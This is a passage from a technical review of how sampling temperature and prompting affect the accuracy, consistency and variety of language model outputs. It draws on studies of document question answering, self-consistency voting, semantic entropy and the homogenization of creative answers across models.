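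The instructions can also narrow the range of responses. When Jain and colleagues asked for "a hard question to humanity", Claude and Gemini already gave widely varied questions. The specific instruction shrank the area their responses covered on a plot of embeddings by about 40 percent. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that narrowing can happen but not how often.

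### What the counts leave out

The temperature columns measure variety across separate requests, while the instruction columns measure it within one conversation, where the model can see its earlier responses. One test prompt comes from a parent who wants a single name for a son and explains that several options cause anxiety. A list of five names would score 5 but would not meet this parent's request.

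The difference matters most for questions with one correct answer. Under the specific instruction that its answer "should remain the same", the model can succeed by copying its first response. That first response comes from the ordinary prompt at temperature 1, so it still varies between users as much as before. An individual user may therefore see consistent answers even though the model is just as uncertain.

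The consistency also did not make the answers more accurate. When GPT-4o wrote all five responses in one reply under the specific instruction, it gave only one distinct answer per question, and 28 percent of its SimpleQA answers were right, compared with 36 percent for independent samples at temperature 1. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. But most of the repeated answers were wrong, and a user who sees the same answer five times may reasonably take the repetition as a sign of confidence.

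In the mathematics category, a model can score highly with wrong solutions, because the count includes them even though the definition of a different strategy assumes that the answer is right. At temperature 1, Mistral 7B produced 4.4 different strategies per problem, more than any commercial model under any method, but it solved about 6 percent of the problems in the mathematics test set. Claude's 2.5 strategies are more useful to a student, because around 70 percent of its solutions were correct.

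A score of 5 is also the wrong goal for a die. Five rolls of a fair die show about 3.6 different numbers on average, and all five differ only 9 percent of the time. The specific instruction asked for "a different pseudo-random option" each time, which produces a shuffled list of numbers rather than independent rolls. A board-game player who noticed that the model never repeated a number could predict the sixth roll from the first five.

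### Whether variety costs quality

Earlier experiments often found that more varied responses were worse. Jain and colleagues argue that much of this trade-off is a measurement error. In such experiments, researchers may count differences in wording as variety and score quality with a reward model, and neither measure accounts for the task.

Their examples of the reward model's scores are persuasive. When the request was to pick a number between 1 and 100, the model scored 42 at 0.35 and 6 at −0.25. It scored a riddle about a map at 0.92 and a riddle about footsteps at 0.07. Nothing in the requests makes one number or riddle better than the other. A language model that varied its number would score lower than one that always answered 42, so variety would appear to lower quality.

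Jain and colleagues replaced the reward model with checklists. A judge model writes up to five yes-or-no questions for each prompt, answers them for each response and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the response meets some criteria, 4 most and 5 all. They describe GPT-4o's trade-off on this scale as "negligible", but their detailed results support that description for some tasks and contradict it for others.

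| Category | Temperature 1 | Specific, repeated requests | Specific, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with one solution | 3.98 | 3.97 | 3.47 |
| Problem with many solutions | 4.66 | 4.26 | 3.66 |
| Encyclopedia question | 4.41 | 4.00 | 3.39 |
| Creative writing | 4.78 | 4.63 | 4.45 |
| Advice or opinion | 4.78 | 4.13 | 4.12 |

When GPT-4o wrote all its responses in one reply, the score on encyclopedia questions fell by a full point, which takes a typical response from meeting most of the criteria to meeting only some. Part of this loss may be due to length rather than variety, because the researchers capped each reply at 1,024 tokens. Five responses in one reply had about 200 tokens each, while each response to a repeated request could use all 1,024. But quality also fell with repeated requests, by 0.4 points on encyclopedia questions and 0.65 on advice. A second perspective on why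 Newton is famous may be less central than the first and omit points on the checklist.

Creative writing gives the claim its best support. With repeated requests, Claude's number of different responses rose from 1.5 to 4.6, while its quality score fell only from 4.73 to 4.53. But the quality scale is also least informative for creative writing. One checklist for a dad joke covers whether the response contains an actual joke, suits all ages, uses puns or simple humor and is concise, but not whether the joke is funny. Ordinary responses already score above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves almost no room to show that one story is much better than another, so the scale could miss a real loss of quality.

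Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which checklist scores agreed well with people's preferences, and two members of the team reviewed the checklists. But the annotators in their own study judged only whether responses differed, and the three commercial models that graded quality had also written many of the responses. All five models in the experiment are now old. The results are good evidence that reward models overestimate how much quality is lost when responses are more varied. They don't show that the loss is close to zero, and they suggest that it is substantial for factual explanations.

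### Whose differences count

A system that gives each category its own instruction must first recognize the category. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same category as the researchers for 86 percent of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 84 percent, GPT-4o for 82 percent, Llama 3.1 8B for 56 percent and Mistral 7B for 46 percent. Random guessing among the eight categories would be right about 12 percent of the time. The two small models did better than that, but a service built on them would still give the wrong instruction about half the time. For example, if the model mistakes a factual question for a request for opinions, it will be instructed to supply other viewpoints. Jain and colleagues think these errors are one reason the small models lost more quality. Newer small models may sort prompts better.

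Some prompts have no single right category. Two of the researchers independently sorted 200 prompts and disagreed on only 11, which suggests that the categories are usable. But those prompts came from research datasets, and everyday requests may be harder to sort. Jain and colleagues matched their taxonomy to a published breakdown of ChatGPT use and found that "seeking information" alone spans four of the eight categories. A question about managing chronic pain, for example, calls for both medical facts and advice. For such prompts, the researchers suggest that the model could use any category that applies or fall back on its normal behavior. Neither option lets a model keep the facts fixed and vary the advice within one response.

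A harder problem is that the researchers wrote the definitions themselves. Under their definition for creative writing, two stories differ if elements such as tone, genre, point of view or theme differ, but other readers may care about something else. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) proposes that the people affected should name the differences that matter to them. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for each difference, such as whether the nurse in a story is a man. The model's default is its average score on each difference across its responses, and a response is more unusual the further its scores are from that default.

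In a test of this approach, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse and collected about 200 stories at temperature 1. Three other models scored the nurse's gender and the type of couple. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male one, with the rest unclear. It was 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. The nurse was almost always called Sarah. When Rios-Sialer began the story with "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the score rose to 0.87 for a male nurse and 0.20 for a same-sex couple. In some stories, the model still made the nurse a woman, usually by introducing a new male character who meets her through work.

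These stories could vary in tone, theme and point of view, and so score well under Jain and colleagues' definition, even if every nurse in them were a woman married to a man. A reader who wants a fresh plot might not notice, but someone who cares about how nurses are portrayed would say the stories had hardly any variety.

Rios-Sialer's method makes such choices explicit, but they still affect the result. The distance between two responses is the square root of the average squared difference in their scores, with every score weighted equally. Two stories that are opposites on one score and identical on three others are 0.5 apart. If another group adds 12 scores on which the stories match, the distance falls to 0.25. Rios-Sialer lets the communities involved choose the scores, so a group that cares about one difference has a reason to object when others add more scores.

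## Sampling experiments on questions with a right answer

On the common view, lower temperatures should give more accurate answers to questions with one right answer. The earlier arithmetic supports this for a well-calibrated model but doesn't show how large the difference is in practice. In experiments, the effect of temperature has ranged from no measurable change to most answers never finishing.

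### Questions about supplied documents

The largest of these experiments tested a common business use of language models, answering questions about documents the user supplies. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) covers 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a total of 172 billion tokens. Roig, who works at the vendor Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer that the models could not have memorized in training.

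Some questions could be answered with a fact from a single document. Others required the model to combine several documents, for example to count or add up entries. Trap questions were about things the documents did not mention, so any specific answer was made up. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The table shows which temperature did best in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

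| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Combining several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes from the last row that setting the temperature to 0 can increase fabrication for most models. The counts don't establish that, because they compare temperature 0 with three higher settings at once. If all four settings were equally good and equally noisy, temperature 0 would come first in about a quarter of the combinations, and it came first in 47 percent. But eight runs at temperature 0 nearly repeat one another, so averaging them removes less of the random variation. Temperature 0 should therefore come first, and also last, more than a quarter of the time even if it is no better or worse on average. So the counts leave open whether temperature 0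 increases or reduces fabrication. They give somewhat better support to the common view on overall accuracy, where temperature 0 came first 60 percent of the time.

The differences were mostly small. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, although it reached 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B. The gap between the best and worst models was 72 points. A company that wants fewer errors would gain much more from comparing models than from tuning the temperature.

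Temperature 0 had a clearer disadvantage with long documents, where some models fell into endless repetition. Given 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran until it hit the length limit on 14 percent of questions at temperature 0, but on only 2 percent at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.6 percent to 0.05 percent. Holtzman and colleagues saw the same self-reinforcing loops in GPT-2, and an occasional random draw lets the model break out of them. Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. A penalty on repeated phrases might also prevent the loops without adding randomness, but Roig did not test one.

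### Facts recalled from memory

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on short questions from three standard datasets, with no documents to consult. For each model and dataset, they collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each question ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose. The small Llama models lost more than 60 percent of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

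The test included only questions on which the model's most likely answer was right, so accuracy started at 100 percent and could only fall. It left out questions on which that answer was wrong, where a random draw might help. The three-token example from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose a calibrated model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on every question, so that A is right on 67 percent of questions, B on 24 percent and C on 9 percent.

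| Temperature | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions that greedy decoding gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 51% | 67% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |

Accuracy falls in both columns, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the selection. But the selection raises the loss from 24 points to 49, which makes the experiment poor evidence of how much accuracy a service would lose by raising its temperature.

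The design is better suited to measuring how firmly a model has learned a fact, which was the aim of Fastowski and colleagues. They define a fact's breaking temperature as the first temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are right. Facts about numbers and places tended to survive higher temperatures than names of people did. They suggest this is because a name usually takes more tokens than a year, and each token is another chance for an error. If the model picks each token correctly with probability 0.95, a one-token answer is right 95 percent of the time and a four-token answer only 81 percent.

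A more recent test found that temperature had almost no effect. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts that sources disagree on, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They ran four open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same. The share of answers that gave both accounts changed by no more than 0.46 percentage points for any model.

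Giving both accounts is a stricter test than being right. The four models did so on only 11 to 23 percent of questions, so that share could not fall far. The share of failed answers, which gave no supported account or contradicted the sources, is closer to an ordinary error rate. Temperature 0 changed that share by at most 1.4 points, reducing it for three models and increasing it for the fourth. These are averages, so some answers may have improved while others got worse, as happened in Verma's tests on mathematics problems.

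### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is the range of temperatures tested. Roig stopped at 1, as did Pan and colleagues, while Fastowski and colleagues went up to 2. La Rosa (2026) writes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the default settings of deployed systems mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models at 0.7 and 1, which are within that range, and at 1.3, which is above it. The models answered grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test and ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test.

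When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the 13 models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Most of the loss came above the usual range, and twelve of the models kept their accuracy at temperatures up to 1. When La Rosa raised the temperature as far as 2 for three models, including two of the robust ones, accuracy eventually collapsed for all three.

The six fragile models failed by producing text that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not by choosing wrong options more often. A second model read a sample of the cut-off answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It labeled every one from temperature 1.3 as degenerate text and every one from 0.7 as coherent reasoning that had run out of space. For three of the six fragile models, accuracy on the answers they completed at 1.3 was within a point of their accuracy with greedy decoding.

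Longer answers are more likely to fail this way. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of permanently derailing the text, a five-token answer would have a 99.5 percent chance of staying on track. That chance would fall to 81 percent for a solution of 212 tokens, the median length on GSM8K at temperature 0.7, and to 67 percent for one of 398 tokens, the median on MMLU-Pro. This fits La Rosa's finding that models collapsed at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K.

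Besides lowering the temperature, another remedy is to use top-p sampling or a similar method that discards improbable tokens before the draw. In La Rosa's comparison of such methods on fragile models, the best one brought accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For the robust models, none of the methods improved accuracy at 0.7 or 1. Pan and colleagues' standard settings for three of their four models already included a top-p of 0.95, which may have helped keep those models' results stable.

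La Rosa used only 50 questions from each test, and the 50 from MMLU-Pro were all about business. A second set drawn from every subject gave similar results for three models. All the models in the study were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and they answered without the extended reasoning phase that many current models use.

Models also differ in how much temperature affects their accuracy within the usual range. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compares six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. The accuracy of two Gemma 4 models barely changed. When the other four answered without a reasoning phase, they became less accurate as the temperature rose, and the success rate of the weakest, ministral-3, fell from 54 to 42 percent. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling*, likewise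 found that temperatures above 0.5 significantly reduced an older Qwen model's accuracy on common-sense questions.

Size and release date don't fully explain which models are sensitive to temperature. La Rosa's fragile group included Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, as well as Hermes-3 and Llama 3.1 8B, which share a base model but had different post-training. Hermes-3 lost 19 points, while Llama lost 38. Post-training can therefore change how much temperature matters, although La Rosa's comparison doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

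For a single answer, the common view is right about the direction of the effect more often than not, but within the usual range the effect is often too small to matter. A developer can check a particular model for fragility without knowing any right answers, because the share of outputs that are unfinished or contain no answer rises when the model becomes fragile. In La Rosa's tests, this measure identified the sensitive models every time.

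### Many lines of reasoning, one answer

A service doesn't have to show the user the first answer it samples. Self-consistency is a method that uses variety inside the system to produce one answer:

1. Ask the model to reason through the problem before it answers.
2. Sample several responses at a temperature above 0, so that the reasoning differs.
3. Take the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
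4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20 percent discount and the user asks for the original price. One response divides $80 by 0.8 and gets $100. Another starts from $80 being four fifths of the price, so one fifth is $20 and the whole is $100. A third makes the common mistake of adding 20 percent to $80 and gets $96, so $100 wins the vote. Several valid methods can lead to the same right answer, whereas mistakes often lead to different wrong answers.

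Voting can therefore give the right answer when greedy decoding gives a wrong one. Suppose that the most probable line of reasoning has probability 0.2 and contains the mistake, so it ends at $96. Five other lines, with probability 0.12 each, end at $100, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over other wrong answers. If greedy decoding follows the most probable line, it gives $96 every time. A single random sample is right 60 percent of the time. The right answer gets a majority in 68 percent of votes with five samples and in 83 percent with 21. Voting succeeds slightly more often than this, because the most common answer can win without a majority.

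Voting also makes the output more stable. Two users who each receive one random sample both get $100 only 36 percent of the time, but if each receives the result of a vote among 21 samples, both do at least 68 percent of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work on self-consistency with large gains on mathematics tests, including GSM8K.

Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most common one, as with the historical date earlier. If the model gives $96 in 60 percent of samples and the correct $100 in the rest, a vote among five is right 32 percent of the time and a vote among 21 only 17 percent. Voting also helps little with a simple fact that the model states in one token, because there is only one path to each answer. With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most likely answer, which greedy decoding would have given with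 a fraction of the computation.

The best temperature can change when a service draws several samples and a program checks them, because more varied attempts may be worth some loss of reliability in each one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) examines whether the attempts should use different temperatures. Harder questions were less likely to share a good temperature, but the trend was weak. Mixing temperatures usually gave only a modest gain over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

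### Disagreement as a warning

The samples also contain information that a vote throws away. If they disagree about the answer, the model may be guessing. Semantic entropy turns this disagreement into a number. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, describe the standard calculation: sample *N* responses, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

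where p(C) is the share of responses in group *C*.

Suppose that a user asks when a town's railway station opened, and the system samples ten responses. Six give 1932 in various wordings, such as "It opened in 1932" and "The station dates from 1932". Three give 1923 and one gives 1930. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The effective number is exp(0.90), or about 2.5 answers. If all ten responses had given the same year, the entropy would be 0.

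Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording, like those in the Feynman test, from counting as uncertainty about the fact. A developer sets a threshold, for instance 0.5, above which the system looks the answer up, sends it to a person to check, or marks it as uncertain for the user. The threshold needs testing on realistic questions, because it will produce false alarms if it is too low and miss errors if it is too high.

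A model's answers to the same question can differ and all be correct. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A system that treats high entropy as a sign of error would wrongly flag correct answers to a question like this.

### Whether a repeatable answer hides doubt

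Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic output because it conceals the model's uncertainty. They are responding to the Thinking Machines Lab's work on making outputs identical, which they consider misguided as a general goal. In one of their examples, a model completing a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Apart from numerical drift, greedy decoding writes "eggs" every time, so a reader can't tell this near-tie from a near-certainty.

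The concern is more serious when the answer is a fact. If a model always gives 1923 as the year the station opened, a user who checks by asking again will get the same date, which will seem to confirm it. People often judge a source by whether its answers stay the same, but greedy decoding repeats an answer whether or not it is right.

However, random output makes the answer less reliable and is a poor way to reveal the doubt. A user who asks about the station once, at temperature 1, has a 30 percent chance of receiving 1923 and sees no sign that another year was possible. Asking a second time produces a different year only 54 percent of the time.

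The service can instead draw and group the ten samples privately, then give every user one answer that states the uncertainty, such as "Probably 1932, although it may have been 1923." If the service fixes the random seeds and removes numerical drift, the hidden samples are repeatable too, so a company that needs identical text for an audit can still report uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues warn that voting methods fail on a deterministic system. This is true if every sample comes from greedy decoding, which makes the samples identical, but not if each sample is drawn with a different fixed seed.

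Sometimes the service doesn't need extra samples. The model has already computed probabilities for "eggs" and "butter" when greedy decoding picks one, so the service could record how close those probabilities were. This works less well for long answers, where a low token probability may reflect a choice between two phrasings of the same fact. Developers who use someone else's model may also be unable to see the alternatives. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate for each token.

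Generating ten samples privately takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, which may be too much for a free chat service but acceptable for a medical question. If six of the ten samples give 1932, the service shouldn't report a 60 percent chance that 1932 is right unless the developer has checked that agreement between samples matches accuracy on similar questions.

The objection is therefore a good argument against showing one greedy answer and measuring nothing else, but a weak one against repeatable output itself. Joshi and colleagues make a stronger case about safety testing. If users will receive sampled responses, testing only one greedy response per prompt can miss harmful outputs that are rare but certain to reach someone among millions of users.

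### Errors that every sample repeats

Private measurement helps more when a model's errors vary more often. If the station opened in 1932 and all ten samples give 1923, semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. Pawar and colleagues found that such consistent errors are common. They tested four models on seven sets of questions. Among the queries a model had answered falsely, the share for which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 percent on a set of financial summaries.

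As a result, semantic entropy was often no better than chance at detecting false answers. Pawar and colleagues scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the seven sets and about 0.62 on the other three.

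Some of these failures may come from the grouping rather than the model. The researchers grouped responses by the similarity of their embeddings, which can be high even when two sentences differ in one important digit. In one of their examples, the right date was December 15, 2022, and the false answer changed only the year, to 2021. If some samples gave one date and some the other, this kind of grouping could put them all in one group, which would count as no disagreement.

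Raising the temperature gives an uncertain answer more chance to vary, but it can make errors harder to detect as well as easier. Pawar and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 with a trained detector that combines semantic entropy with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts, the detector's score rose from 0.63 at temperature 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On the ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46 over the same range, which is worse than chance. Because the detector uses both measures, these results don't isolate the effect on semantic entropy.

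This remedy is limited because a model will still choose a wrong answer with a ten-point lead in its scores almost every time at temperature 2, so ten samples will nearly always agree. Many models would also produce broken text at that temperature, and the samples would then disagree for reasons unrelated to the fact.

As models improve, a larger share of their errors may be ones they repeat across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew larger, while repeated errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent. A warning based on disagreement between samples would therefore catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. All four types of detector in the study struggled with repeated errors.

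Different models often repeat different errors, though, so *Too Consistent to Detect* proposes a detection method that adds evidence from a second model's internal activity. The method detected repeated errors significantly better across three families of models. If one model always gives 1923 as the answer and is wrong, another hundred samples from it would repeat the mistake, but a second model trained on other data may help reveal it.

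## Sampling experiments on stories and ideas

In experiments, models repeat themselves heavily on open-ended requests even at temperature 1. Higher temperatures make the text more varied, but it tends to become incoherent before many new ideas appear. These results cast doubt on the common view that a high temperature supplies the plentiful variety users need for creative work.

### Repetition within one model

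The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. More than half were requests for creative content. The researchers collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 of these queries, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then calculated the average similarity (one minus the embedding distance) between each model's responses to the same query. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79 percent of model-query pairs, while responses to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

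That comparison exaggerates the problem, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked instead at pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In one of the *Artificial Hivemind* tests, 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8. Models therefore repeat ideas more than the shared prompt explains, but a score of 0.8 doesn't establish that two responses contain the same idea.

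Counting ideas is more informative. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, *Artificial Hivemind* described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 81 percent of responses and a weaver in 14 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some responses offered several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave only one, 85 percent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86.

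So the description of two clusters was wrong, but a user who asks for one metaphor about time will probably still get a river. Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. Across twelve topics, including love, travel and food, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the responses that the labeling model could classify.

People might favor the river metaphor too, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

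For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 and counted the functionally different ones. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 and Claude 3 Opus 2.0. In a small human comparison, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" twice, "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". The researchers' suggestions included Oolong, Winter, Tony and Greg.

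The researchers considered their own answers a low estimate of human variety because they all worked or studied at one university. But they also knew they were building a test of variety, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The human names are certainly more varied, but an owner might still prefer a model's name, such as Silver Mist, to a human's, such as Greg. The prompts also included die rolls and factual questions with several answers, so the averages don't measure creative writing alone.

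### Likeness between models

A user who is tired of one model's ideas can try another. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 models three creativity tests to see how much that would help. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a given word and keep adding the next word that comes to mind. One example, in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, goes from fire through candle, wax and honey to zebra. In the third test, participants name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

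Wenger and Kenett used seven models from different companies for the main comparison. Originality measures how much an answer differs from the prompt or, in the third test, how unrelated the ten nouns are. The last two columns give the average embedding distance between answers from different models and between answers from different people.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
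|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A model's answer was about as original as a person's, but the models' answers were much more like one another than people's were. Part of the gap on alternative uses came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, which halved the gap. They also compared their participants' answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common, and found broadly similar variety.

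These results suggest that asking a second model adds less than asking a second person. They don't show how much one model's answers differ when a user asks it the same question repeatedly, because the comparison is between models.

*Artificial Hivemind* also compared models with one another and found that the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The bottom of that range is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs with different ideas, so the least similar models may share little beyond the topic and a general style. In the most striking match, two Qwen models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Matches between models from different companies were usually partial. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for phone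 cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

### Whether newer models are more alike

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and listed alternative uses for ten objects, once each, at temperature 1. The researchers grouped the models into nine successive release periods and compared models from different companies within each.

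On alternative uses, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat, which is closer to what users ask, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each company in each period, and the trend was downward every time, so a few unusual models probably didn't cause the decline. However, more companies release models now than in 2023, and the new companies could account for part of it. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the data can't show whether individual models have become more repetitive.

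*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026, using at least 30 responses per prompt and 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Over those years, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that did.

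Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance between models fell, by 10 percent. But when they matched responses sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6 percent. They had people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning, and the sentence-level measure correlated with those ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.42 for ordinary embedding similarity. This is a good reason to doubt that models from different companies are converging on the same ideas. It is weaker evidence that they are moving apart, because some of the largest increases in distance were in how responses open and close, which matters little to someone looking for a new plot. The finding that individual models repeat themselves more is better supported, since it holds on most of the measures.

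### What temperature changes in a story

Early evidence suggested that temperature has little to do with creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that higher temperatures were associated with slightly more novel stories and, more strongly, with less coherent ones. Wenger and Kenett tested temperature in the 2026 *PNAS Nexus* version of their study. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that raising it made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish that no longer did what the task required.

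Stories can repeat the same elements even at a high temperature. KQED, a public broadcaster, describes a test by Liwei Jiang, who led the *Artificial Hivemind* research. Jiang turned up the temperature and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 50-word story about a colorful toad's adventure. The model kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip and including a hungry hawk and mushrooms.

The hawk keeps appearing because sampling works on tokens, and many different sequences of tokens describe the same event. "A hawk swooped down", "Above him circled a hungry hawk" and "Suddenly, a hawk appeared" begin with different tokens but put the toad in the same danger. The probability that the story contains a hawk is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that contain one. Sampling can therefore vary the wording freely while a hawk remains almost certain.

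The plot changes only if the model samples a different token at one of the few points that decide it. Suppose that where the story names the attacker, the model gives "hawk" a probability of 95 percent and "fox" 5 percent. Suppose also that at an ordinary point, only one token fits, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens equally share a total probability of 0.1 percent. The softmax formula then gives these figures.

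| Temperature | Stories with a hawk | Chance of nonsense at each ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 92% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% |

When the temperature is high enough for one story in eight to have a fox, nearly a third of the tokens are nonsense. Real probabilities are more complicated, because several tokens usually fit and some unsuitable ones are likelier than others. But a higher temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, and far more of those tokens are nonsense than interesting plot turns.

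Top-p sampling removes most nonsensical words, but it can also remove sensible, less likely ones such as "fox". With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, every story gets a hawk because "hawk" alone has more than 90% of the probability. *Artificial Hivemind* used these settings for its main results and called them highly random, which overstates their randomness.

The researchers also tried temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set that fraction to a tenth. Fewer responses were nearly identical, but 81 percent of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about other sampling methods, because human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

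Stories can also repeat a plot without repeating the same words. *Echoes in AI* (2025) calls recurring story elements "echoes". In one set of 100 generated texts, 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Counting common words would detect the bakery but could miss more abstract echoes, such as the same turn of events in different settings. Similarly, Lee and Jeon (2025) found that six models wrote more uniformly about some social groups than others, yet the models' uncertainty about the next token hardly differed between groups. Lee and Jeon think this explains why adjusting the temperature doesn't fix the problem.

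Single words that a model strongly favors can be just as hard to get rid of. Patel and colleagues report that in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), "ocean" appeared in more than 90 percent of the models' response sets on the test that asks for unrelated nouns.

### Asking for different ideas

Users can change the plot directly through the prompt, for instance by asking for a story without a hawk. General requests for creativity are less effective. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as bold and original as possible and promised them $200 for the top score. On the alternative uses task, the distance between models rose from 0.46 to 0.58, which closed about two fifths of the gap with people. A prompt to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.49, so the request for boldness may not explain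 the whole increase.

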